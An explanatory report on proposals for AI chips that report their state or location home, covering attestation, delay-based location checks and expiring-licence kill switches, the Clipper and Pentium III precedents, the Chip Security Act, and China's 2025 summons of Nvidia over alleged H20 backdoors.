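# Objections by chipmakers and foreign governments to AI chips that report home

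## What a reporting chip sends, and how silence becomes a warning

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Most of the chips in this dispute are data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A phone-home feature is any function that lets such a chip, or the software running beside it, send information about itself to a party outside the owner's premises. Some researchers and members of the US Congress want exported chips to have one, so that a strange report, or no report at all, would warn that someone had moved a chip or tampered with it. Chipmakers, their trade associations and foreign governments have resisted phone-home features and, more strongly, remote shutdown. Much of the argument is about whether phone-home features would lead to remote shutdown.

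### Why the whereabouts of a sold chip matter

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the controls are meant to limit adversaries' use of the chips for military work and surveillance.

BIS grants or refuses a licence before the sale, but the trouble usually comes later, through diversion, when a controlled chip is moved to a place or user not allowed to have it. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the common route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

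BIS has few inspectors to visit the data centres where the chips should be, and smugglers can deceive the ones it sends. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. A dummy server cannot produce a cryptographic signature that only the missing chip could make.

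That signature can be trusted only if nobody has altered the chip that makes it. Every report passes through firmware, the low-level code that starts and runs the chip, and an owner who could replace the firmware could make the chip report anything. So anyone who relies on location reports also needs reports about tampering.

### One attestation, step by step

In remote attestation, a chip sends a cryptographically signed report to a distant checker, called the verifier, to prove its identity and the state of its firmware. Nvidia sells this feature to customers who want to know that a GPU is genuine and unmodified before they put sensitive data on it, and did not develop it for export control. The company leaves much of the process undocumented, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed it for the H100 chip by intercepting the messages between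 the driver software and the hardware.

In the factory, Nvidia burns a unique, permanent secret key into fuses on each chip and signs a certificate that ties the matching public key to that GPU. When the chip starts up, it measures its firmware by computing hashes, which are short strings that change if anyone alters the code. The chip then combines the fused secret key with some of these measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key, and uses the first key to certify the second.

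To check a chip, the verifier sends it a nonce, a random number that the verifier has not used before. The chip includes the nonce in its report and signs the report with the attestation key. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes this process for the H100's generation of chips. The nonce lets the verifier tell that the chip produced the report for this request, as IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) explains. Otherwise, an owner could record one good report and replay it for years.

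The verifier first follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, since a compromised driver might supply a false one. It checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, and it checks the signature on the report. Then it fetches Nvidia's signed list of expected values for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares the list with the 64 measurement records in the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

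The report contains hashes, version numbers and identifiers, but nothing about the model on the chip or the data going through it. It does identify the chip, and the connection that carries it reveals an IP address, which often gives a rough location without any separate attempt to measure it. Nvidia runs a cloud verifier and, according to its privacy notice, collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify the GPU. Customers can run a verifier on their own machines instead, but the one that Gu and colleagues traced still contacted Nvidia's servers for the revocation checks and the expected values.

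A clean report is good evidence that a chip's firmware is unaltered, but weaker evidence that nobody has physically attacked the chip. The H100 is not designed to defend against someone who opens the package and probes the silicon. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a person with physical access might extract the chip's key. They propose identifying each GPU by quirks of its hardware instead, which has so far worked in small-scale tests.

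### Check-ins, and what a missed one means

An attestation describes a chip at a single moment. Monitoring needs a series of them, so proposals add check-ins, which are reports that a chip should send at set intervals. A check-in is missed if the report does not arrive.

A missed check-in matters because stopping a report is easier than forging one. Forging a report requires the secret key, but an owner can stop one by unplugging a cable or blocking a port. The chip's security design doesn't prevent this because, as Gu and colleagues note, it protects confidentiality and integrity but not availability. Someone who has moved a chip to a forbidden country can therefore let it report and risk exposure, or keep it quiet. If the verifier knows when to expect the next report, a missing one will also raise suspicion.

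IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper that much of the later work builds on, treats chips as suspicious if they never report or stop reporting. Either is a tamper signal, meaning an odd report or a missed check-in that gives reason to inspect a chip. It doesn't prove tampering, since networks fail, chips break and owners switch machines off. An unsigned outline of a possible system, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would have owners report events such as resale and decommissioning, so that an expected silence raises no alarm. The system would also compare readings over hours or days before flagging a chip. Avellar and Grunewald would first rely on continuous remote checks, then send inspectors or ask for a live video tour when an anomaly appears.

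A chip cannot report while it is in a crate without power or a network connection. Yet according to Transformer, most smuggling happens in this period, between export and installation. Regular check-ins do not cover a chip that has never reported, so a scheme would need a deadline for each exported chip's first report and a record of which chips were due.

### Turning delay into distance

Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. GPS is a poor choice because its signals are hard to receive in data centres and an attacker can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Most proposals instead use a server at a known location, called a landmark, which sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply.

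Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the round trip takes a time *t*, the signal has covered at most 200,000 × *t* kilometres there and back, so the chip can be no farther away than half of that:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × *t* ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. IAPS worked through two examples using real network timings to a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which gives a limit of 933 km and makes it implausible that the chip is in China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds one way, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. The area within that distance includes Japan and much of China, so the check cannot rule out China, and the chip should be investigated.

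Shanghai is in fact only about 1,400 km from Osaka. The bound is loose because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. For the same reason, a long delay is very weak evidence that a chip is far away. IAPS found that round trips between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds and those between Seoul and Bratislava about 349, although Bratislava is about nine times farther from Seoul. A short delay can prove that a chip is near, but it can't show where the chip is within the circle or who is using it. For example, when a Chinese firm rents computing power in Malaysia, the chip is still where it should be.

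Several landmarks narrow down a chip's location better than one, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. In a test reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), timings from several points matched the true data-centre location and ruled out nine of eleven false ones.

Dorsey (2026) argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that attackers who try to cheat the method can add delay but never remove it, so they can only make the circle larger and draw attention to themselves. This is right for the strict bound as long as the signal stays in fibre, but a radio or laser link could in principle beat it. Calculating with the speed of light in a vacuum would prevent this, but the 10-millisecond circle would then grow to 1,500 km, and IAPS suspects that legitimate chips would fail such a test often, perhaps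 more than half the time. Dorsey's claim is weaker for systems that shrink the circle by assuming typical internet delays, because a leased private fibre line, faster than the ordinary route, makes a chip look closer than it is. IAPS estimated that such a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which is not much for the owner of a large cluster. And if someone extracted the key from a chip, a computer next to the landmark could answer in the chip's place.

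The method can also work without revealing a chip's exact location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that would time its own messages to landmarks, possibly without identifying itself to them, and report only that it was in a permitted area.

### Four functions, and who controls each

Public debate often groups these checks with two more alarming ideas, kill switches and backdoors. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip or cut its performance. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device without its owner's consent. Transformer points out that a delay-based location check needs neither. There are four separate things a chip might do: report its state, report its location, restrict its use, or shut down.

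**Reporting state** needs no new hardware on the H100, only software on the server to request the report and a verifier to check it. Whoever runs the verifier learns the result, and Nvidia, which signs the expected values, decides what counts as normal. Reporting gives nobody control of the chip, and a failed check changes nothing inside it. The owner can also refuse to take part, though refusing raises suspicion.

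**Reporting location** needs a little more. IAPS considers a pure software solution feasible, while Avellar and Grunewald expect it to take a firmware update, which would cost under $1 million to develop, and a network of landmarks, which would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Neither approach requires new silicon, though better physical protection for the key would. Researchers have run a rudimentary version on H100s, and Nvidia has since released an optional monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Whoever runs the landmarks and keeps the results holds the power. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, the chipmaker builds the landmarks, and BIS asks exporters or owners to start the checks.

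**Restricting use** means limiting what a working chip will do, such as which jobs it runs or how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Firmware is sometimes enough, but limits on joining chips into large clusters would probably need new designs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates chip-level versions as speculative. The maker, perhaps under a regulator's orders, can set a limit once, when it designs the chip or releases the firmware. A fixed limit doesn't require the chip to report to anyone.

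**Disabling the chip** gives a distant party continuing power over it. The best-developed proposals use expiring licences. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a small signed file that allows one particular chip a set number of clock cycles. The chip counts them down and halts at zero unless it has another licence. Petrie thinks that firmware alone could do this on chips with common security features, which the H100 appears to have, and that a proof of concept would take about three months. A sturdier version needs new hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits across the chip, each blocking some essential operation until it receives authorisation. Ten thousand of them would take up about half a percent of an H100.

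Both designs stop the chip when permission fails to arrive rather than sending an "off" signal, which could not reliably reach a smuggled chip in an unknown, shielded room with no internet connection. A failed check-in gives an inspector a reason to visit while the chip keeps working, but a missing licence stops the chip, whether its owner is a smuggler or a hospital with a broken connection and no licences in reserve. Whoever holds the key that signs the licences therefore controls whether the chips keep running. The 2024 design gives the key to a regulator, since a chipmaker would have a conflict of interest, while *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, allows for either. Ansari judges the main objection to remote disablement to be "political, not technical": many states will not accept foreign control over the key, and nobody has worked out in detail how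 several countries might share it.

The four functions are engineered separately, but a buyer has some reason to worry that one could lead to another. IAPS's list of responses to a suspicious location includes "region locking", which disables a chip whose location nobody can verify. An update could add Petrie's firmware licences to chips already in use, and a location check might arrive the same way. Owners could decline the update, so Petrie suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for their next purchase.

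## Earlier disputes and the first proposals for AI chips, 1993 to July 2025

Buyers had reasons to distrust chips that report home long before anyone proposed one for AI. In the 1990s the US government promoted a telephone chip with built-in wiretap access, and Intel sold a processor that could give its serial number to websites. China's government responded by keeping official computers with the Intel chip off the internet. People arguing about AI chips still cite the American cases, and some get the details wrong.

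### The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police decode them. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the programme as voluntary. Buyers would get stronger encryption than many products then offered. Each device would have two keys, held in separate databases, and officials with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both and listen in.

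*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains the mechanism, which Matt Blaze had tested as a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. Two Clipper chips encrypted their traffic with a temporary session key. Before they could communicate, they exchanged a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which held the chip's serial number, a copy of the session key encrypted with a second key unique to that chip, and a 16-bit checksum. Police who intercepted a call would take the serial number to two escrow agencies, each of which held a share of the chip's unique key. With both shares, police could decrypt the session key and then the call.

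Clipper gave a third party the content of conversations, which an AI chip's attestation report does not contain. In both cases, though, the owner is asked to accept a function that serves somebody else.

Almost nobody outside the government wanted the Clipper chip. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, found that only two of the 320 comments in the official consultation were favourable. Many experts did not trust the government to hold the keys. Companies disliked an expensive chip with a single supplier, and they suspected that the voluntary standard would become compulsory. They had some grounds for this suspicion, since AT&T had announced a telephone encryption device without any police access in 1992 and the government then intervened. Blaze recounts that the government persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a significant quantity of the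 new model, and that AT&T recalled the old one. Markoff (1994), in *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping*, reported that industry also feared foreign customers would avoid equipment if the US government kept a set of keys.

The flaw Blaze found in 1994 concerned the checksum. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything without a valid access field, but it did not have the sender's unique key, so it could test only the field's checksum. Because a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, a user could try made-up fields until the chip accepted one, and then use the strong encryption while sending a field that was useless to the police.

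This let users escape the control, but Blaze told Markoff that it did not help anyone break into Clipper conversations. NIST (1994), the standards agency that had helped design the system, replied that government researchers had always accepted that a user could nullify the access feature with enough time and trouble.

Opponents of AI chips that report home often use Clipper as a warning about hackers. Nvidia cited it in August 2025, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group critical of location-verification legislation, wrote that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Blaze's account contradicts that claim. Clipper is good evidence that owners can defeat a control they dislike. The equivalent for an AI chip would be a forged check-in, but even this comparison is loose, because nobody can forge an H100's digital signature by trying 65,536 values.

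Blaze makes a separate and sounder argument, that the growing database of users' keys was a very attractive target for eavesdroppers, however good the chip was. Hardly anyone bought Clipper devices, so this danger was never tested. A database of where every exported AI chip is would also attract spies, although stealing it would not let them read what the chips were processing.

By January 1995 a market analyst was calling Clipper dead. In 1995 and 1996 the government proposed software schemes in which private companies would hold the keys, and offered looser export rules in return. Opponents nicknamed these Clipper II and Clipper III and defeated them too. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the death blow, while Blaze thinks the cost of special hardware and the problem of guarding the keys would have made the idea fail anyway. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* says the decisive factor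 was industry's argument that escrow would hold back American technology companies' growth abroad. The flaw can't be the whole explanation, because the later schemes, which did not depend on the Clipper chip, also failed.

### Intel's processor serial number, 1999 to 2000

Intel's processor serial number is closer to the AI-chip proposals, since it identified a machine without revealing what the machine was doing. In January 1999 the company said that each new Pentium III would carry a unique number. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*, the chip would by default send the number to websites that requested it, to help confirm customers' identities. Users could turn this off, but it would come back on whenever they restarted the computer.

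Privacy groups announced a boycott with a parody of Intel's logo that read "Big Brother Inside". Within hours Intel promised software that would keep the function off unless the user turned it on. The groups were not satisfied, because a website could still require the number for entry. Any optional reporting service has the same problem, since the owner's right to refuse means little if a supplier or regulator insists.

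The computer makers IBM and Dell went further than Intel and shipped machines with the function disabled, The Independent's *Network* reported. Intel eventually agreed to help manufacturers turn it off in the factory. In spring 2000 Intel dropped the number from its next chip, code-named Willamette, though Nextgov's *Intel* (2000) noted that the Pentium III would keep it. Accounts differ on why Intel gave up. In a Wired story reposted by the mailing list Politech (2000), an unnamed Intel source said the benefits could not outweigh the damage to the company's reputation. Intel told The Register (2000) that privacy had nothing to do with it. The Register blamed customers' suspicion and software firms' lack of interest.

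That lack of interest had a technical reason. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Intel's Processor ID* (1999) that although nobody could change the number, a website had to rely on software on the user's computer to read it, and that software could report a false one. He expected programs that randomised the number to appear within days, so that wrongdoers would evade the system and only uninformed users would lose their privacy. Remote attestation fixes this particular fault because the chip signs its own report.

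Schneier did see one good use for the number, which was tracking stolen processors. Thieves were hijacking lorries full of Pentium IIs, and a database of stolen serial numbers would let resellers and customers check what they were buying. Intel had said it would not use the number that way. Advocates of location verification now want roughly this kind of tracking for smuggled chips.

The Register's *China says no to Pentium III, chip IDs and Win98* (July 1999) reported that China's Ministry of Information Industry had told domestic computer makers to turn off the Pentium III's serial number. The 13 manufacturers it briefed reportedly replied that NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Yugoslavia had opened their eyes to American "hegemonic ambitions", and that the most reliable protection was to use Chinese products.

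*The Wolf Has Come* (Cao, 1999), an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, described the notice in more detail. Government offices and critical industries such as banking and telecommunications had to disable the serial number on any Pentium III machine they bought. Even then they could use the machine only on its own or on an internal network, which implies that the ministry did not trust the number to stay disabled. Cao was more afraid of remote attack, and the article mentioned speculation about a future war in which "by turning off a computer you turn off an enemy country". The serial number could not turn anything off, but Cao discussed it alongside that threat and concluded that China needed its own operating system.

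### China's own trusted-computing module

China developed a domestic alternative to one kind of security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a small component that protects a computer's cryptographic keys, records which software loaded at start-up, and can report this record to a checker. It does for an ordinary computer much of what attestation does for an H100. The Trusted Computing Group, an international industry body, wrote the TPM standard.

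Accounts differ on when China banned foreign TPMs. Ye, in the South China Morning Post, dates the ban to 1999 and attributes it to national security. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, says the Chinese cryptography regulator began treating TPMs as core encryption products in 2007, after which foreign companies could no longer make or sell them in China. The widely used version of the TPM standard came out only in 2003, but the two accounts are consistent if Ye means China's general rules on commercial encryption, which date from 1999, and the regulator applied them to TPMs later.

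China meanwhile wrote its own standard, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which has a similar purpose to the TPM. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, the government formed a working group in 2006, and a specification followed in December 2007. In 2015, vendors could still legally sell only security chips that the Chinese regulator had certified, according to *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China*, an ICMC conference presentation from that year.

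The separation was never complete, and it has loosened. China voted in 2015 to make TPM 2.0 an international standard, as the Trusted Computing Group reported in *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015). Around 2020 the Trusted Computing Group added SM2, a Chinese encryption method, after its members in Greater China proposed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) found that Beijing had considerably eased its restrictions on foreign firms' commercial cryptography. When a draft standard for printers and other office devices would have made the TCM compulsory, foreign suppliers objected to the cost of replacing their TPMs, and the final 2024 version made it optional. According to Lenovo's server manual *TCM/TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)*, the built-in TPM is not supported in mainland China, but customers there can install either a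 TCM or a TPM adapter.

So China has not objected to attestation itself. It wanted domestic designs, its own algorithms and certification by its own regulator, and it accepted more foreign technology once it had them. An Nvidia GPU offers none of these, because its chain of certificates ends at Nvidia.

### The review of Micron, 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, can act more directly against a foreign chip. On 31 March 2023 it opened a cybersecurity review of products sold in China by Micron, an American maker of memory chips. The case did not involve any announced reporting feature. Less than two months later the CAC said it had found relatively serious security problems that posed a major risk to the supply chain of China's critical information infrastructure. It told the operators of that infrastructure to stop buying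 Micron's products.

The CAC did not disclose the problems, so outsiders could not test the finding. The US government said the restrictions had no basis in fact, and many observers saw them as retaliation for the American chip controls of the previous October. The CAC was thus able to close part of the market to an American chipmaker without publicly showing that a backdoor existed. A chipmaker that adds a phone-home feature at the US government's request would give the regulator something concrete to cite.

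### The first designs for AI chips

Detailed proposals for AI chips appeared in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from CNAS, proposed building on security features that many processors already had. A chip could prove to its maker or a regulator that its firmware was unaltered, or prove facts about its use, such as how much computing it had done. It would also need a renewable operating licence from the maker or regulator, so the plan included a way to disable chips remotely.

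CNAS argued that this required neither secret monitoring nor backdoors. That is right if a backdoor is by definition hidden from the owner, but the licence is still a kill switch, because somebody else can disable the chip by refusing to renew it.

The RAND Corporation, another think tank, published its own plan the same month. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the plan includes an expiring offline licence of the kind that Petrie describes and a mechanism that fixes which other chips a chip may communicate with. Neither depends on regular reports, so RAND's licence could halt a chip that never reported its location.

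The Center warns that attackers could exploit such mechanisms to make American chips useless, though the method would depend on the design. If chips need licences that expire, a thief who copied the signing key could issue licences to smuggled chips, a way around the controls like the one Blaze found. To disable other people's chips, an attacker would need a different method, such as blocking renewals or finding a fault in the circuit that enforces the licences.

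Delay-based location checks, such as the scheme IAPS published in 2024, were much less intrusive. The landmark's operator learns only the chip's maximum distance from the landmark, and the check itself cannot disable anything. The Center correctly objects that delay-based methods are often unreliable for pinpointing a location, but an export check only needs to rule out the wrong country. The Center's other objection, that a location does not reveal who controls the server, is harder to answer.

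### The Chip Security Act as introduced in May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025), a location-verification bill, on 8 May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced a similar bill a week later. Around the same time, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of its AI chips being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* (2025).

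The Senate bill covered the advanced chips that BIS controls (export-control categories 3A090 and 3A001.z), the computers and other products that contain them (4A090 and 4A003.z), and anything in a successor category. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require location verification on every such product before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. A draft amendment of 15 July, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year.

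The bill allowed any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure that was feasible on the date of enactment. The Center predicted that chips would need extra components and more power, but the bill required neither.

The bill required the holder of an export licence to inform BIS promptly on obtaining "credible information" that a product was in the wrong place or had gone to the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. Tampering included disabling or spoofing the location check. The bill set no interval for check-ins and did not specify whether a missed one counted as credible information. The Center's claim that manufacturers would have to monitor their chips continuously therefore goes beyond the text, though a strict Secretary might have read it that way. The Secretary could also verify and record each exported product's location and ownership, so a foreign buyer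 had to assume that the information would reach the US government.

In a second stage, the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense would assess mechanisms beyond location verification within a year, including ways to prevent tampering, ways to verify what work a chip was doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. They would have to consider the costs and any new vulnerabilities. If the Secretary of Commerce found a mechanism appropriate, exporters would have to adopt it within two years of the assessment. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025) explained that this longer timetable allowed for the years that new chips take to develop.

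The fear of a kill switch rests on the phrase about functionality, which could cover slowing a chip down or stopping it. The Center concluded that manufacturers would "in effect" have to install a kill switch. The bill ordered only a study of the idea, but the Secretary could later have made it compulsory without another vote in Congress. An objector could reasonably oppose the location requirement because of what the same law allowed later. The bill's instruction to prioritise confidentiality applied only to the second-stage mechanisms, not to the location checks that would come first.

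Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-led the House bill, said in Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) that the technical tools existed to keep powerful AI technology out of the wrong hands. Earlier that month, he had said that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products, and had called for rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. His claim about tracking was well founded, since the H100 could already sign reports and a location check needed mainly software and landmarks. But a location check detects diversion after it has happened. Preventing a smuggled chip from working would require the start-up lock, which was the part foreign buyers had most reason to resist.

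The Trump administration took up only the milder idea. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to "explore" using new and existing location-verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The passage did not specify what a chip would send or who would receive it. It set no deadline, required nothing of chipmakers and did not propose letting anyone disable a chip.

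## China questions the security of Nvidia's H20, July 2025 to October 2026

On 31 July 2025, eight days after the White House published that plan, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for Chinese customers. The regulator cited the American proposals for location verification as one reason. Beijing then discouraged firms from buying the H20, and in 2026 it let in small numbers of a much more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200.

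### A chip made for China

Nvidia launched the H20 in early 2024, after the US had tightened its chip controls. TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* describes it as a downgraded member of the Hopper family, which includes the H100. Nvidia lowered the H20's performance to meet the US limits, but the chip still ran CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that many AI developers depend on. By April 2025, Nvidia reportedly had about $18 billion of Chinese orders for it.

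That month the US government said Nvidia would need an export licence to sell the H20 to China. This amounted to a ban, and Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). In July, about two weeks before the summons, the Trump administration cleared the chip for sale again, as Tang reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025), and Huang announced the news in Beijing. Nvidia then ordered another 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, an order Asia Times valued at about $3.6 billion.

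The H20 was therefore about to return in large numbers, but China was already unenthusiastic about it. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), partly blamed public remarks by two US cabinet members, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick. They had called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip that was not advanced, and had said that selling it could curb the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on the messaging app WeChat that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors. It said manufacturers could use special signals to turn on a camera or microphone, or to make a device collect data and send it back. The ministry suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

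### What the CAC alleged and what it asked for

In a short statement explaining the summons, the CAC said that serious security problems in Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light and that American lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features on exported advanced chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking, location and "remote shutdown" were already mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20s it sold in China and to submit supporting documents, but did not publish a list of the documents it wanted.

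It cited three laws, each with an article that lets officials summon a company when they discover a significant risk. Geopolitechs sets out the texts: Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law covers network operators, Article 44 of the Data Security Law covers organisations that process data, and Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law covers those that process personal information. These articles don't quite fit Nvidia, which mostly sells chips for other companies to run. They also apply only once the authority has found a significant risk, which makes it more noticeable how thin the published grounds were.

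In a summons (*yuetan*), Chinese officials question a company and can require it to fix problems. Chinese law does not usually treat this as a penalty. A separate article of the Cybersecurity Law allows fines when a supplier refuses to fix a security defect in its product, but the maximum is 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial sum for Nvidia.

The greater danger was a cybersecurity review, the procedure the CAC had used against Micron. If the H20 failed one, it could face the same purchasing ban, and private firms might avoid it too. Geopolitechs stressed that, as of 31 July, no Chinese official had used the words "cybersecurity review". *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, later cited a Wall Street Journal report that the government was putting Nvidia's processors through a security review. There is no record of a published decision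 like the one that ended the Micron case.

### Testing the three grounds

The claim about recently discovered security problems is the hardest to assess. Outsiders could not check it because the CAC did not identify a vulnerability, a firmware version or the person who had found the flaw. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the official English report, was more cautious than the CAC's statement, saying that Nvidia's chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks".

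The claim about American lawmakers is true, as the Chip Security Act shows. But the bill had not passed, so it imposed no requirements, and Tang noted that it had not advanced since its introduction. Even if Congress had passed it that summer, it would have applied only to later exports. The bill is therefore evidence about what future chips might contain, not about the H20s already in Chinese data centres.

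A cautious regulator could still reasonably question the H20, and object to depending on Nvidia, without believing that the chip had a backdoor. An update could add a location check to a chip already sold, and a company that builds its business on Nvidia's chips will need replacements that may fall under a new law.

The CAC's claim about experts mixes up tracking and shutdown, which were at very different stages of development. The CAC did not name its experts, and heise wrote in *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) that it knew of no confirmation that mature tracking and shutdown technologies existed. The closest public match for the tracking claim is Representative Foster's remark in May that Nvidia's products already had much of the technology. Foster was arguing for a law, which would probably have been unnecessary if Nvidia had already been tracking its exported chips.

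Calling the tracking technology "mature" is an exaggeration, but it has some basis, since the H100 has an attestation feature and researchers have run rudimentary location checks on the chip. Asia Times also cited unnamed IT experts who thought Nvidia could locate chips through two of its management tools, the Nvidia Management Library and Data Center GPU Manager, because each GPU has a unique serial number. But data-centre operators run those tools on their own machines, so Nvidia would need the operator's cooperation or some hidden channel to receive the results. The same article compares this with Google's tracking of the chips in its own data centres, but that example shows only that an owner can keep an inventory of its chips.

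Others thought even open tracking was impractical. Asia Times quoted Joseph Hoefer, a Washington government-relations strategist, as saying that real-time tracking was "simply not feasible at scale". Huang had said in May that finding AI chips after their sale was impossible. Both overstated the difficulty, since delay measurements can sometimes show that a chip is not in a particular country.

There was much less evidence that the H20 could be shut down remotely. CNAS and Petrie had published designs for expiring licences, but those designs were not evidence that Nvidia had built such a mechanism, let alone put one in the H20.

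Some news reports treated the claim about Nvidia's technology as a claim about the H20 itself. Caixin Global's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the CAC had said tracking and shutdown technologies were built into the H20. In Geopolitechs' full translation, the experts had said only that Nvidia's technologies "for computing chips" were mature, and the regulator then asked Nvidia to explain the risks in the H20. The Chinese wording allows either reading, and the CAC did not clarify it.

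Neither the CAC nor any Chinese laboratory or independent researcher is on record with a technical finding that the H20 contains a backdoor or a kill switch. Chinese specialists discussing the case mostly spoke of possibilities. In a China Daily article reposted as CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, described what would happen to Nvidia "if" its chips had backdoor risks. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association, said tracking was technically viable but would severely damage Nvidia's business if the company did it. The technology columnist Wang Xinxi, quoted by Asia Times, wrote that Nvidia "may have already added" location tracking, because its chips have private areas where they encrypt data.

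The lack of a finding is only moderate evidence that the chip is clean. Asia Times mentioned Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, among others, in connection with the argument that someone could plant malicious code while a chip was being made, packaged or tested, and that customers would struggle to notice. Remote attestation can't settle the matter either, because it shows that a chip is running the firmware Nvidia approved, which does not reassure a buyer who suspects Nvidia.

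### Nvidia's denial and the attacks in state media

On the day of the summons, Nvidia told reporters that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". It made the same case at greater length in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The documents it gave the CAC are not public.

Nvidia's short denial ruled out remote access and control but did not address tracking, which the CAC had also asked about. Attestation can reveal roughly where a chip is without giving anyone remote control of it. Nvidia could therefore have been telling the truth about backdoors while selling chips that could help reveal their own location.

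On 1 August a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company. Reuters reported on it in *Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*, carried by InnovationAus, and news outlets around the world attributed it to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. The China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, pointed out that the commentary had never appeared in the printed paper. Meng Fanzhe, a young editor on the commentary page, had written it for the paper's WeChat account, where it also had a video version, and signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy".

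The printed commentary page signals the leadership's views, while China Media Project called Meng's post an "attack-dog tactic" made to spread on social media. The post was official enough to worry Nvidia's customers, but it didn't commit the leadership to a ban. It offered no technical evidence and left Nvidia to prove that the chip was secure. Nvidia could not fully do so, because no set of documents can show that a chip with billions of transistors has nothing hidden in it.

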